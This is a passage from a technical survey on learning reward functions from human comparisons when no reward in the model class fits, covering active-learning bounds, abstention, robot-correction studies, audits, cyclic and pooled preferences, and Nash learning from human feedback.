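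A learner might try to get around this by asking about many comparisons at once, such as "Would you accept every price below 40?" *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies how far such questions reduce the number of rounds when some member of the class is correct, and how complicated the questions have to become. A learner can also ask whether at least a given share of the prices in some range is acceptable. An efficient algorithm from 2024 learns linear classifiers from questions of this second kind under bounded noise. If the noise is at most η, the algorithm reduces the error to η + ε with a number of questions that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Under agnostic noise, a learner using these questions still needs at least on the order of 1/ε of them, even for a class whose members each pick out a single item.

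### Questions the learner makes up

The guarantee assumes that the learner draws its pairs from D, whereas Sadigh and colleagues' driving system constructs its own. Constructing questions has clear attractions when the class is right. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares the two approaches for linear classifiers through the origin, the form that linear rewards take on feature differences. A learner that makes up its questions needs about n·log(1/ε) answers for n features, whatever the distribution. A learner restricted to drawn pairs can come within a factor of about log³ n of that, provided that D meets two conditions:

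- No plane through the origin contains a positive share of the feature differences.
- Every open set of directions, taken together with the opposite directions, contains some of them.

If either condition fails, there are distributions where a learner that asks only about drawn pairs needs on the order of 1/ε answers, no matter how many pairs it looks through, while one that can make up questions needs only on the order of log(1/ε). Preference data can easily violate the condition on planes. When two outcomes have the same value for a yes-or-no feature, their difference on that feature is zero, so all such differences lie in one plane. Even when both conditions hold, the learner may have to look through an enormous number of pairs to find the useful ones.

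Sharma's results assume that some classifier in the class is correct. When none is, made-up questions can lead the learner to the wrong reward. Suppose the program that generates prices produces those from 50 to 52.5 more than twice as densely as those from 45 to 50. Most of its questions in the disputed range then fall where 52.5 is right. A² would discard 45 at the confidence level the user asked for, because 52.5 is better on the distribution of the learner's questions. Importance weights would correct this only if the designer knew how common each pair is under D and in the generator's output.

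Some learners that make up questions have weaker agnostic guarantees. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and gives an efficient algorithm whose error is at most a constant times the lowest in the class, plus ε. In the price example, 52.5 would be acceptable with a factor of 2. The algorithm uses about min(1/p, 1/ε) + d questions, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the share of the rarer answer. If a perfect classifier exists, the learner can quickly find examples of the rare answer by asking about extreme cases. This shortcut is unreliable in the agnostic setting, where no algorithm can avoid the min(1/p, 1/ε) term.

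It may also be unclear which comparison distribution matters. A designer who expects a robot to work in k different homes might want a reward that does well on the comparisons typical of each. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) gives an upper bound for this case. When ε is small relative to the misfit, the bound contains a term d·ν/ε², which is the rate for random questions. The bound therefore no longer guarantees a saving over random questions, though it doesn't rule one out.

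### Minimising a smooth loss

Reward learners minimise a surrogate loss, usually the logistic loss, rather than the number of disagreements. In the price example, the logistic loss moved the target away from 45. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (Ganju, Aiyer and colleagues, 2025) examines when active learning with such a loss still works.

Earlier methods of this kind use the fact that the learner can predict the person's choice by knowing only which outcome has the higher reward, not how much higher it is. Once the learner is sure which outcome that is for some pairs, it can ignore those pairs and minimize the loss only on the rest. This does no harm if the class contains the function with the lowest possible loss, since that function fits best on every subset of pairs.

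When no reward in the model class matches the judgements, the best fit depends on which subset of the data we fit. The logistic fit is 47.5 for all prices, 45 for prices from 40 to 50, and 52.5 for prices from 50 to 55. A learner that narrows its questions therefore changes its target, and it may already have discarded the function that best fits the remaining pairs. Ganju and colleagues state that the existing analyses fail at this point.

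They replace realizability with a weaker condition for convex classes, where any weighted average of two members is also a member. Roughly, where the person's answers lean clearly one way, the best function in the class must lean that way by some minimum amount that doesn't shrink as the person's lean gets stronger. The class may therefore get the strength of preferences wrong. Under this condition, a low excess surrogate loss implies a low excess error, and their algorithm matches the accuracy and number of labels of earlier methods. They give an example where the condition holds although no function in the class is even approximately right.

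The exchange rates don't meet this condition. At a price of 47.5, the fitted reward is indifferent, while the person refuses every time. The conclusion fails too, because an exchange rate of 47.5 has no excess logistic loss but an excess disagreement of 2.5 points. The result covers classes that get the strength of a person's preferences wrong, but not classes missing a feature that reverses some of those preferences.

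### Whether a patchwork is still a reward

Different functions fit best on different subsets, so Ganju and colleagues' algorithm returns a combination of functions from the class, using each one to make predictions in the region where it is confident. Returning such a combination instead of a single member of the class is called improper learning. This is harmless for classification, but anyone using it to learn a reward has to check whether the combination still assigns each outcome a number.

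For the price offers it does. Use an exchange rate of 45 for prices up to 50 and one of 52.5 for higher prices, and the patchwork reproduces every answer the person gives. We can turn it into a reward by giving acceptable offers a score of 1, unacceptable ones −1 and refusal 0. The reward is no longer linear in the price, and there is no single exchange rate to report, but it fits better than anything in the class. (Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm would find it, as the condition fails here.)

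This works because every comparison has the same alternative, refusal. When outcomes can appear against each other, a patchwork may contain a cycle. Suppose a reward is confident about a pair if its two scores differ by more than 1.5:

| Outcome | Score under the first reward | Score under the next reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

The first reward function confidently predicts only that A beats B, so the next one is used for the other two pairs. It predicts that B beats C and that C beats A. No single reward function can reproduce all three predictions, even though each came from a reward function.

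If the person's judgements run in the same cycle, the patchwork describes them better than any reward could, but a planner still can't use it to pick the best of A, B and C. The designer could fit an ordinary reward to the patchwork's predictions, but that reward must contradict at least one of them, so the designer would again have to decide which contradictions to accept.

### Leaving hard comparisons undecided

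Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy avoid the 1/ε² lower bound by letting the learner abstain on some comparisons. An undecided comparison costs slightly less than a random guess, so the measure of error becomes

P(the learner predicts and is wrong) + (1/2 − p) · P(the learner abstains),

where p is a small positive number. With p = 0.01, abstaining costs 0.49. The learner must keep this total within ε of ν, the error of the best reward that always answers.

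To see why this helps, take a single pair on which the person picks A with a probability of either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. A learner that abstains pays 1/2 − p, which is less than ε above the best possible error of 1/2 − ε, and it doesn't need to ask anything. In general, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm needs about

θ · d/p²

answers, times the square of a logarithm that includes 1/ε. They make no assumption about the noise or about whether the class is right. For exchange rates, the number of answers grows as log²(1/ε), whereas without abstention it can grow as 1/ε².

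The saving depends heavily on p. At p = 0.01 the factor 1/p² is 10,000, which is as large as 1/ε² for ε = 0.01, so the saving appears only for much smaller values of ε. At p = 0.1 the factor is only 100, but the learner is penalized less for not answering. If the system eventually has to choose and tosses a coin for each undecided pair, its disagreement rises by p times the share of undecided pairs. When that share is large, p has to be about as small as ε to preserve the ordinary guarantee, which makes 1/p² about as large as 1/ε² again. Abstention therefore saves answers only if the undecided pairs can be settled by something better than a coin toss. A household robot could ask the person when such a choice comes up, but a training process that needs a score for every output could not.

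*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) makes the method computationally practical and extends it to misspecified models. Its main algorithm abstains only where the person's answers are close to 50/50, which also keeps the learner from wasting questions on noise. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) adds that for a single repeated comparison, the number of answers needed does not have to depend on ε. After a fixed number of answers, the learner can either tell which outcome the person prefers or conclude that the two are nearly level.

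When no reward in the class matches the person's judgements, a comparison can be hard for the learner even though the person finds it easy. A learner that abstains on prices from 45 to 52.5 and is right everywhere else has a total loss of about 3.7 percent at p = 0.01. That is 1.2 points above ν, so the learner would satisfy a guarantee with ε = 1.5 points without deciding any price in that range. The person has a firm answer for each of those prices, which look difficult only because of the reward class.

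## Doubting the model class itself

A learner can find the best exchange rate in its class without noticing that the person refuses some offers for reasons unrelated to the rate. Strict elimination, Bayesian updating and the agnostic algorithms all search for the right reward, or the best one, among the candidates. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) argues that a robot should also consider whether any of its candidates is right, and should learn less from human input that none of them explains.

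In one example, a robot arm carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm away because they want more distance. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for the cup's distance from people. The push also lowers the arm a little, so an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

### Low apparent rationality as a warning

Most learners fix β, the Bradley-Terry model's measure of how reliable the person is, in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate it together with the reward. They work with costs, where lower is better, and assume that

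P(behaviour | w, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of the behaviour under weights w).

The robot keeps a probability for every combination of weights w and β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If some w makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, the probability concentrates on that w and a high β. If the behaviour looks poor under every w, the best explanation is that the person acts almost at random, so the probability moves to low values of β. At β = 0 all weights predict the same random behaviour, and the robot learns nothing about w. The weights must have a fixed length for this to work, because doubling them and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged.

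Bobu and colleagues tested this on twelve people who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup. The robot's cost function had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to infer a high β at the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it inferred a low β for all weights.

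Two other cases were harder. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that people were avoiding the laptop. It was less confident with all twelve demonstrations, because other people had ignored the laptop. In the last case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did have a feature for this. The best path under that feature drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration often looked irrational. Together, the twelve demonstrations still favored the right weights.

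A low β can therefore mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people act, even if its reward class is fine. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell this problem apart from an inadequate reward class. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* is about wrong models of how people act in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour.

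### Learning less from unexplained corrections

Updating every combination of w and β is too slow when a person pushes a moving robot, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. For each push u, the robot computes u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. It then estimates

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the person puts on saving effort. Suppose that only downward force changes the cup's height. If someone pushes with one unit of force downwards and five sideways, the sideways part is wasted as far as height is concerned, and the difference in the formula is 25. With only 0.2 units sideways it is 0.04, so β̂ is 625 times as high. The first push was probably about something other than height.

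The robot then changes its weights by

w_new = w − α · g · (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path),

where α is a step size and g lies between 0 and 1. The more likely it is that the push concerned a feature the robot knows, the larger g is. Earlier methods in effect set g to 1 for every push. To relate β̂ to this probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from twelve people whom they had told what to correct. On average β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

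In their user study, another twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each fault had two tasks, one in which the robot had the relevant feature and one in which it did not. Everyone tried both the old update and the new one. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with the new update (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference between the updates (p = 0.9991).

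In a survey, participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the new update (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or understanding it (p = 0.46). This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about a missing feature still hasn't learned what the person wanted. The study had only twelve participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds, and the researchers chose which preferences participants would teach.

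### Questions the learner never asks

People push a robot when they see it do something wrong, so the robot receives corrections without having to search for its mistakes. An active preference learner only receives answers to the questions it chooses, and its model class may explain those answers very well.

Suppose a learner in the exchange-rate example also estimates β and has settled at 52.5 without ever asking about band 2. Its questions all fall near 52.5, where the person answers exactly like someone who has that exchange rate and never makes mistakes. The estimate of β therefore rises without limit, and the learner is most confident in its model class where using that class has led it to the wrong conclusion.

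Random questions would lower the estimate, and the logistic model would fit best with an exchange rate of 47.5 and a β of about 0.36. These values describe a hesitant person who accepts a price of 50 about 29 percent of the time, although the real person never hesitates at any price.

We could try to make the learner ask questions that test its model class by building doubt into its prior. Suppose the prior assigns 95 percent probability to β = 1 and 5 percent to β = 0, where β = 0 means that the answers are coin tosses and no exchange rate explains them. After 400 questions near 52.5, these probabilities are unchanged, because both values of β predict roughly even odds there. By the approximation used earlier for information gain, another question near 52.5 would yield about 0.002 bits. A question at 47.5 would now yield about 0.1 bits, since a refusal there would be strong evidence for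 β = 0.

Unfortunately, questions at very low or very high prices are worth slightly more, so the learner asks those first. The person answers as expected, and each such answer halves the odds that β is 0. After about eight answers, the learner goes back to asking about 52.5. A single β for all comparisons can't represent the possibility that the model class is wrong only in one narrow band.

Learners that query only the disagreement region also miss mistakes that all the surviving rewards share, since they never ask about pairs on which those rewards agree. This is why A² can sometimes find a nearly best reward before it could measure that reward's error, a property that Balcan and colleagues call "almost contradictory". In the price example, about 45 well-placed questions settle which of the two exchange rates is better, but measuring the better rate's error to within a percentage point,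 with the same 99 percent confidence, would take about 1,600 random questions.

### An audit by random comparisons

A simple way to find out is to draw pairs at random from the comparison distribution D, including pairs the learner considers settled, and compare the person's answers with the learned reward's predictions. If the reward disagrees with the person on a share e of comparisons, and the person always answers the same question the same way, then n random questions miss every disagreement with probability

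(1 − e)ⁿ.

For the best exchange rate, e equals the misfit rate of 2.5 percent. The chance that a hundred random questions reveal no misfit is therefore 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 percent.

| Disagreement of the learned reward | Chance that 100 random questions miss it | Questions needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 2.5% | 8% | 119 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 40% | practically zero | 6 |

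The last row is the earlier case in which binary search went wrong because of a band holding 0.1 percent of comparisons. Finding the band would take thousands of random questions, but six are usually enough to show that the learned reward is bad. An audit is therefore well suited to strict elimination. If the answers to 100 random questions all agree with the reward, we can be 95 percent confident that it disagrees with human judgements on less than 3 percent of comparisons.

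A contradiction in the audit shows that the learned reward is wrong somewhere, but another reward in the class might still be right. If the learner has settled at 52.5, the audit will probably find refusals in band 2, which an exchange rate of 45 fits. To show that no reward in the class is right, the audit must also include an acceptance from the lower half of band 3. No exchange rate fits both the refusals and this acceptance, and Gordan's theorem can confirm this. If the learner then uses the audit answers to choose a new reward, auditing that reward requires fresh random questions.

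### Telling slips from misfit

Suppose the person slips at random on 10 percent of answers. In an audit of 100 questions, the exchange rate of 45 will contradict about 12 answers, about 10 because of slips and 2 because of real misfit. The total alone doesn't show this split, because a person who slipped on about 12 percent of answers and otherwise agreed with the exchange rate would produce the same total.

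The learner can separate slips from real misfits by asking each of the 12 questions four more times. It counts a contradiction as real if at least three of the four new answers also go against the reward. A slip passes this test about 0.4 percent of the time, and a real misfit passes about 95 percent of the time. The check takes 48 questions.

Repeating a question to estimate how often a person slips assumes that the slips are independent. People may remember their earlier answers, so the repeats should be spaced well apart. The repeated question must also be the same in every respect the person can see. If the program records the price but not the supplier, it may repeat an offer of 47 with a different supplier, and a person with steady judgements will seem to have changed their mind. Unsteady answers can therefore also come from a missing feature. Steady contradictions may come from a missing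 feature or from cyclic judgements, and enlarging the model class removes only those caused by a missing feature.

### Enlarging the reward class

If the misfit persists, a designer can try a larger class. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests two ways to automate this, both as future work. The robot could keep several classes, some richer than others, and switch when β is low for every reward in the current one, or it could ask the person for new features.

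Whether a richer class needs more answers depends on how much it reduces misfit. In the bound for DHM, the main term for small ε is θ·d·ν²/ε², where d measures how rich the class is and ν is the misfit rate. If θ stays the same, quadrupling d while halving ν leaves this term unchanged.

The smallest way to enlarge the model class is to add one feature. In the price example, a feature for the distrusted supplier removes all the misfit and adds one weight to learn, but the answers don't determine that weight. With the exchange rate at 52.5, any penalty for the supplier above 7.5 units of price reproduces every answer. A penalty of 10 would mean accepting this supplier's goods at a price of 20, while a penalty of 40 would mean refusing them. D contains no such offer, so the learner could distinguish these penalties only by asking a question from outside D. If a system learns its features from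 data, the engineer doesn't have to think of the supplier, but the system still needs data in which the supplier varies independently of the price.

A Gaussian process replaces the weighted sum with an unknown function and assumes only that similar outcomes have similar rewards. A setting called the range controls how quickly the reward may change. With a short enough range, the process can represent a person who accepts, refuses, accepts again and refuses again as the price rises, but each answer then gives little information about distant prices. To be sure of finding a band as narrow as the lower half of band 3, the learner has to test every stretch of 2.5 units, which takes 40 questions. Binary search narrows the scale to the same width in six. A second feature that needs the same resolution raises the 40 questions to 1,600. A longer range would require fewer questions but would smooth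 over the narrow bands.

Neural networks can learn features and combine them in almost any way, so they can remove most misfit caused by a limited class. But they also make the remaining misfit harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that an expressive class may always contain some reward that fits a given human input, so the robot mistakes misfit for slight noise. The robot needs many more inputs, and more varied ones, so that no single wrong reward can fit them all.

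A flexible class also leaves more of the reward undetermined. If the person always picks the better outcome, then r and r³ predict the same answer to every comparison. A linear class usually contains only one of them, and enough varied comparisons fix the weights up to a common factor. A neural network can represent both, and they can rank gambles differently. The logistic model distinguishes them, but only by assuming that the person's error rate measures how much they care, which may be wrong.

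### Targeted questions for neglected features

*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the robot has the right feature but the person has taught it badly. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on the laptop and forget to keep the mug away from people. The demonstrations then contain misleading information about distance from people, which a standard Bayesian learner has to undo before it can make progress.

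The method starts by sorting the features into three groups. It uses a test from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) to find features that the demonstrations neglected, and a language model to find irrelevant ones. It then builds a new prior for the weights:

- For features that the person taught well, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
- For neglected features, it discards that information and starts with a flat prior.
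- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the prior near zero.

Most of the uncertainty is now in the neglected features, so a learner that maximises information gain automatically asks about pairs that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

In simulation, the new prior improved the learned reward by 13 percent after five questions and by 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study didn't test how well the whole method works when the robot has to find the neglected features itself.

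Explanations also had a drawback. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved at first and then got worse. If people consider only the distance to a person, their answers contain no information about how to trade that distance off against the laptop. One participant similarly wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

None of this enlarges the class, because the method works only with the candidate features it is given. In the price example, the method would help if the program recorded suppliers but the person had never demonstrated a preference about them. If the program doesn't record suppliers, the targeted questions can't be about them.

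### Non-realizability in agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how ideal agents should reason and act, treat the lack of a correct hypothesis as normal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, so it can't hold an exact model of it, let alone of every way the world might be. The paper is mostly about models of the world, but its points about Bayes' rule apply directly to preference learning.

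Without realizability, Bayes' rule still limits how badly the learner predicts. If a hypothesis h has prior probability π(h), the learner's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of h by at most

log(1/π(h)),

however long the sequence of observations. A learner that starts with 1,000 equally likely exchange rates therefore never falls more than about 10 bits behind the best of them. But this only covers the questions it actually asks. The learner at 52.5 meets the guarantee easily, because 52.5 predicts the answers to its own questions better than 45 does.

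Demski and Garrabrant list problems beyond prediction: the posterior may oscillate forever, the probabilities may not match real frequencies, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may all be bad. A reward is a hidden variable, since the learner observes only choices. Steinhardt and Evans apply this concern to inverse reinforcement learning, noting that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals but offers much less guidance on inferring unobserved quantities correctly. In the exchange-rate example, if the person distrusts one supplier, the price they are really willing to pay is 52.5, but the exchange rate that best predicts their choices is 45. A learner with the price-only class can therefore predict as well as that class allows and still be wrong about what the person wants.

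Such errors matter more once a planner optimises the reward, since it tends to pick outcomes that the reward overrates. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian estimate corrects for this only if we trust the prior, which means assuming realizability again. They also discuss quantilization, which doesn't require that assumption. The planner draws options from a distribution on which the reward's average error is at most c, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of those at random. The expected overestimate is then at most c/f, so choosing from the top 1 percent can multiply the average error by 100. To use this bound, a designer needs a value for c. An audit by comparisons can't provide one, because it counts wrong answers without measuring how far off the scores are.

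In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and leaves open which applies. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies this for a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. An adversary may pick any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The learner has to do nearly as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis and prepared for the worst case.

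This could make the price example realizable. No exchange rate describes the person, but the hypothesis "accepts up to 45, refuses above 52.5, and may do anything in between" is true. It makes no prediction for 7.5 percent of comparisons and is correct on all the others. However, vaguer hypotheses can give weaker guarantees, because the guarantee is relative to the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. The hypothesis "the person may do anything" is also true, but it guarantees almost nothing.

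Kosoy and Pathak prove that, for a linear version of the problem, a polynomial-time algorithm falls short of this benchmark by a total that grows as about √T over T rounds. No learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard. A simpler and slower version of their algorithm starts with a small set of outcomes it treats as possible. It repeats an action many times and enlarges the set if the average outcome falls outside it, whereas strict elimination only ever shrinks its version space. Their theorems don't yet cover preference learning, because their learner is given the reward for each outcome, which a preference learner has to find out.

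All these approaches assume that the person has a settled judgement about every comparison. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work together to maximise the person's reward, also assumes that the person knows that reward. But people may have clear preferences only in familiar situations and have to work out an answer in unfamiliar ones. Someone can sincerely report an exchange rate, and confirm it when asked again, without ever having considered an offer of stolen goods. A learner that assumes the person already knows the reward has no reason to ask further. Without that assumption, it would construct cases that separate features that normally occur together, such as a low price and an honest seller. Random audits can't replace these constructed cases, because such offers are rare under D. So far this is only advice about which questions to ask, and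 there is not yet a theorem about what the learner converges to.

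## Whether the best-fitting reward is the right target

In the exchange-rate example, an agnostic learner ends at 45, and a Bayesian learner that asks random questions ends at 47.5. If the person's refusals in band 2 come from distrust of one supplier, the price they are really willing to pay is 52.5. We have to decide what a learner should estimate before we can say which one is right.

The case for the best-in-class reward is practical. For any comparison distribution D and any finite class, some reward disagrees with the person least often, so the target exists. Agnostic algorithms get within ε of it after a provably bounded number of questions, without modeling why the person departs from the class. When the misfit rate ν is small, the target also predicts most of the person's answers, as 45 does for 97.5 percent of them. Prices and answers alone can't identify 52.5, because someone who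 disliked prices from 45 to 50 would give the same answers.

### The target changes with the comparison distribution

If some reward fits every judgement, it has zero disagreement under every D. Otherwise, which reward is best depends partly on D. In the price example, if the distrusted supplier loses more than half its business, the best exchange rate jumps from 45 to 52.5, even though the person and the reward class stay the same. The rate jumps because band 2 then holds fewer comparisons than the lower half of band 3.

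We can bound the error from measuring agreement on the wrong distribution. If no comparison is more than C times as common in use as it is under D, a reward's disagreement in use is at most C times its disagreement under D. The learner can drive this bound to zero in a realizable problem, but when no reward fits, it can't get the bound below Cν. With ν at 2.5 percent and C at 10, the best reward under D could be wrong on 25 percent of comparisons in use. This would be true of 45 in a market where a quarter of all offers cost between 50 and 52.5.

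The target of a logistic fit also depends on D, because the fit minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over D. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if some reward in the class reproduces the real preference probabilities, the fit recovers them for practically every pair in the data, however rare. If none does, the fit is a compromise between pairs, weighted by how often each one appears.

They also show that a designer can make the Bradley-Terry model fit by drawing the winning outcomes from one source and the losing outcomes independently from another. The best score for an outcome is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. But this fit results from how the designer built the data, so it is not evidence that a person's judgements follow a reward.

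The designer can choose D to match the comparisons that matter if someone knows in advance which ones those are. This is harder when a robot acts on the learned reward, because the reward then affects which outcomes occur.

### Cyclic judgements

If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every strict ranking gets at least one of these pairs wrong. Suppose 50 percent of comparisons are between A and B, 30 percent between B and C, and 20 percent between C and A.

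| Ranking, best first | Judgement it contradicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 20% |
| C, A, B | B over C | 30% |
| B, C, A | A over B | 50% |

The other three rankings each get two pairs wrong. The best-in-class reward therefore misranks only the pair that the learner asks about least often, and a planner using it picks A, although the person prefers C to A. If the learner had asked least often about A and B, the planner would have picked B.

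The logistic fit also sacrifices accuracy on rarely queried pairs, but more gradually. Dong and colleagues work through a cycle in which each outcome beats the next with probability two-thirds. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the log-odds add up to 3·log 2 around the cycle, whereas differences between scores around a cycle always add up to zero. With the frequencies in the table, the best logistic fit predicts A over B with probability 57 percent, B over C 50.5 percent and C over A 42.5 percent. The error on each pair is inversely proportional to how often the learner asks about it, and on the rarest pair, C over A, it is large enough to reverse the preference.

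Whether this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Extragradient Preference Optimization* (2025) cites May (1954) for the view that we can't assume human preferences are transitive, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites more recent evidence of cycles in human preference data. Pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent can also produce cycles. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward can represent the majority's preferences exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that if at least three people each rank n responses at random, with some rankings possibly more likely than others, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

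That rules out a perfect reward for a large set of responses, but we can infer little about ν from it. A single cycle among a thousand responses involves only three of about half a million pairs. Whether best in class is a good target depends on the share of comparisons that a reward must contradict.

### When the answers come from different people

Developers of language models usually fit one reward to answers from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward, which could be who is answering, the day, or the instructions they were given.

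If every pair is equally common and any scores are allowed, the logistic fit provably ranks outcomes by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each outcome by its average chance of beating another. This is because, at the minimum of the loss, each outcome's predicted average win rate equals its real one, apart from a small correction if the fit penalises large scores. An outcome's predicted win rate rises with its score, so ranking outcomes by score gives the same order as ranking them by real average win rate.

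Suppose six people in ten rank the outcomes A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A. The majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so there is no cycle. A's average win rate is 60 percent, B's is 70 percent and C's is 20 percent, so the logistic fit puts B first. The ranking A, B, C disagrees with the fewest answers, 27 percent, compared with 33 percent for B, A, C. If the learner stopped asking about C, the logistic fit would also put A first, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. Putting B first is reasonable in one respect, since nobody ranks it last. But a designer who wants the majority's choice would get B instead of A, and might not notice. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss can make the fit follow majority preferences.

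Neither ranking reflects how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose four in five users are well off and each lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but 80 percent of answers go against it, so both the logistic fit and the count of disagreements rank leaving it out higher.

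If hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each outcome's value, then under a mild condition the logistic fit to comparisons ranks outcomes by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. So this objection applies equally to every method that learns only from comparisons.

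They also tested a real mixture of preferences, a public data set in which some raters chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others chose the less harmful one. A reward trained only on the harmlessness answers scored the harmful response higher on 3.7 percent of prompts designed to elicit one. A reward trained on both kinds of answers did so on 25.1 percent. Their alternative learns a range of scores for each response, and a cautious version uses the low end of that range. The cautious version cut the rate to 13.4 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

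*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average utility can be lost this way. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the method produces. In the paper's model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and answers by the Bradley-Terry formula with reliability β. If people pick their least favourite outcome over their favourite 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6. At this β, choosing the outcome with the highest fitted reward has a distortion of at most about 5.5, and no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.3 if each person answers only one question.

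The guarantee for fitted rewards gets much worse when the trained model must stay close to the original one, a restriction developers commonly impose. A small example based on the proof shows why. Suppose β is 5 and almost every comparison involves outcome c.

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Outcome a beats c in 3.2 percent of comparisons and b beats c in 3.6 percent, so the fit scores b above a. In a direct comparison, 71 percent of answers would favour a, but the learner hardly ever makes that comparison. The ranking of a and b doesn't matter if the model can produce c. But if the original model almost never produces c, the restriction leaves a choice between a and b, and the trained model favours b, even though b's average utility is 0.03 and a's is 0.19.

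Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with β in this setting, and that it has no upper limit if the two outcomes in a pair aren't drawn independently. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes, also fits a Bradley-Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Choosing without a reward

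Some methods avoid forcing preferences onto one scale. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, estimates the probability P(y beats y′) for pairs of responses and then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing responses, that no other policy beats:

π* = the π that maximises the smallest value of P(π beats π′), over all rival policies π′.

For the cycle of A, B and C, the solution is to choose each a third of the time. When six people in ten rank A first, the solution is to choose A every time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution mixes responses if and only if no response beats every other by a majority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) counts this mixing as an advantage over Borda count, which picks one winner even when the group has no consensus. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the simultaneous game with a sequential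 one.

Nash learning also avoids the objection about D, because how often a pair came up doesn't matter once the learner knows its win rate. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion is the lowest any method can guarantee from one answer per person, whatever the distribution of questions and however tightly the developer restricts the model. At β = 4.6, that distortion is about 2.3.

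However, the theorem assumes accurate win rates. In practice a neural network estimates them, and if no network in its class fits the judgements, the estimates again depend on which pairs were common in the data. A mixture may also suit some uses better than others. A chatbot that varies its answers may serve a divided public well, but if a robot picks A, B or C at random for one person, that person will still prefer one of the other options to whichever it picked.

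### High agreement and bad outcomes

A reward with a small misfit rate may be acceptable when the comparisons in use resemble D, but it can still lead a planner to a bad outcome. Agreement weights every comparison by how common it is, whereas a planner picks the outcome with the highest reward. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes, and a reward ranks 999 of them correctly but puts the worst one at the top. The reward is wrong on only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.2 percent, but a planner that maximises it picks the worst outcome every time.

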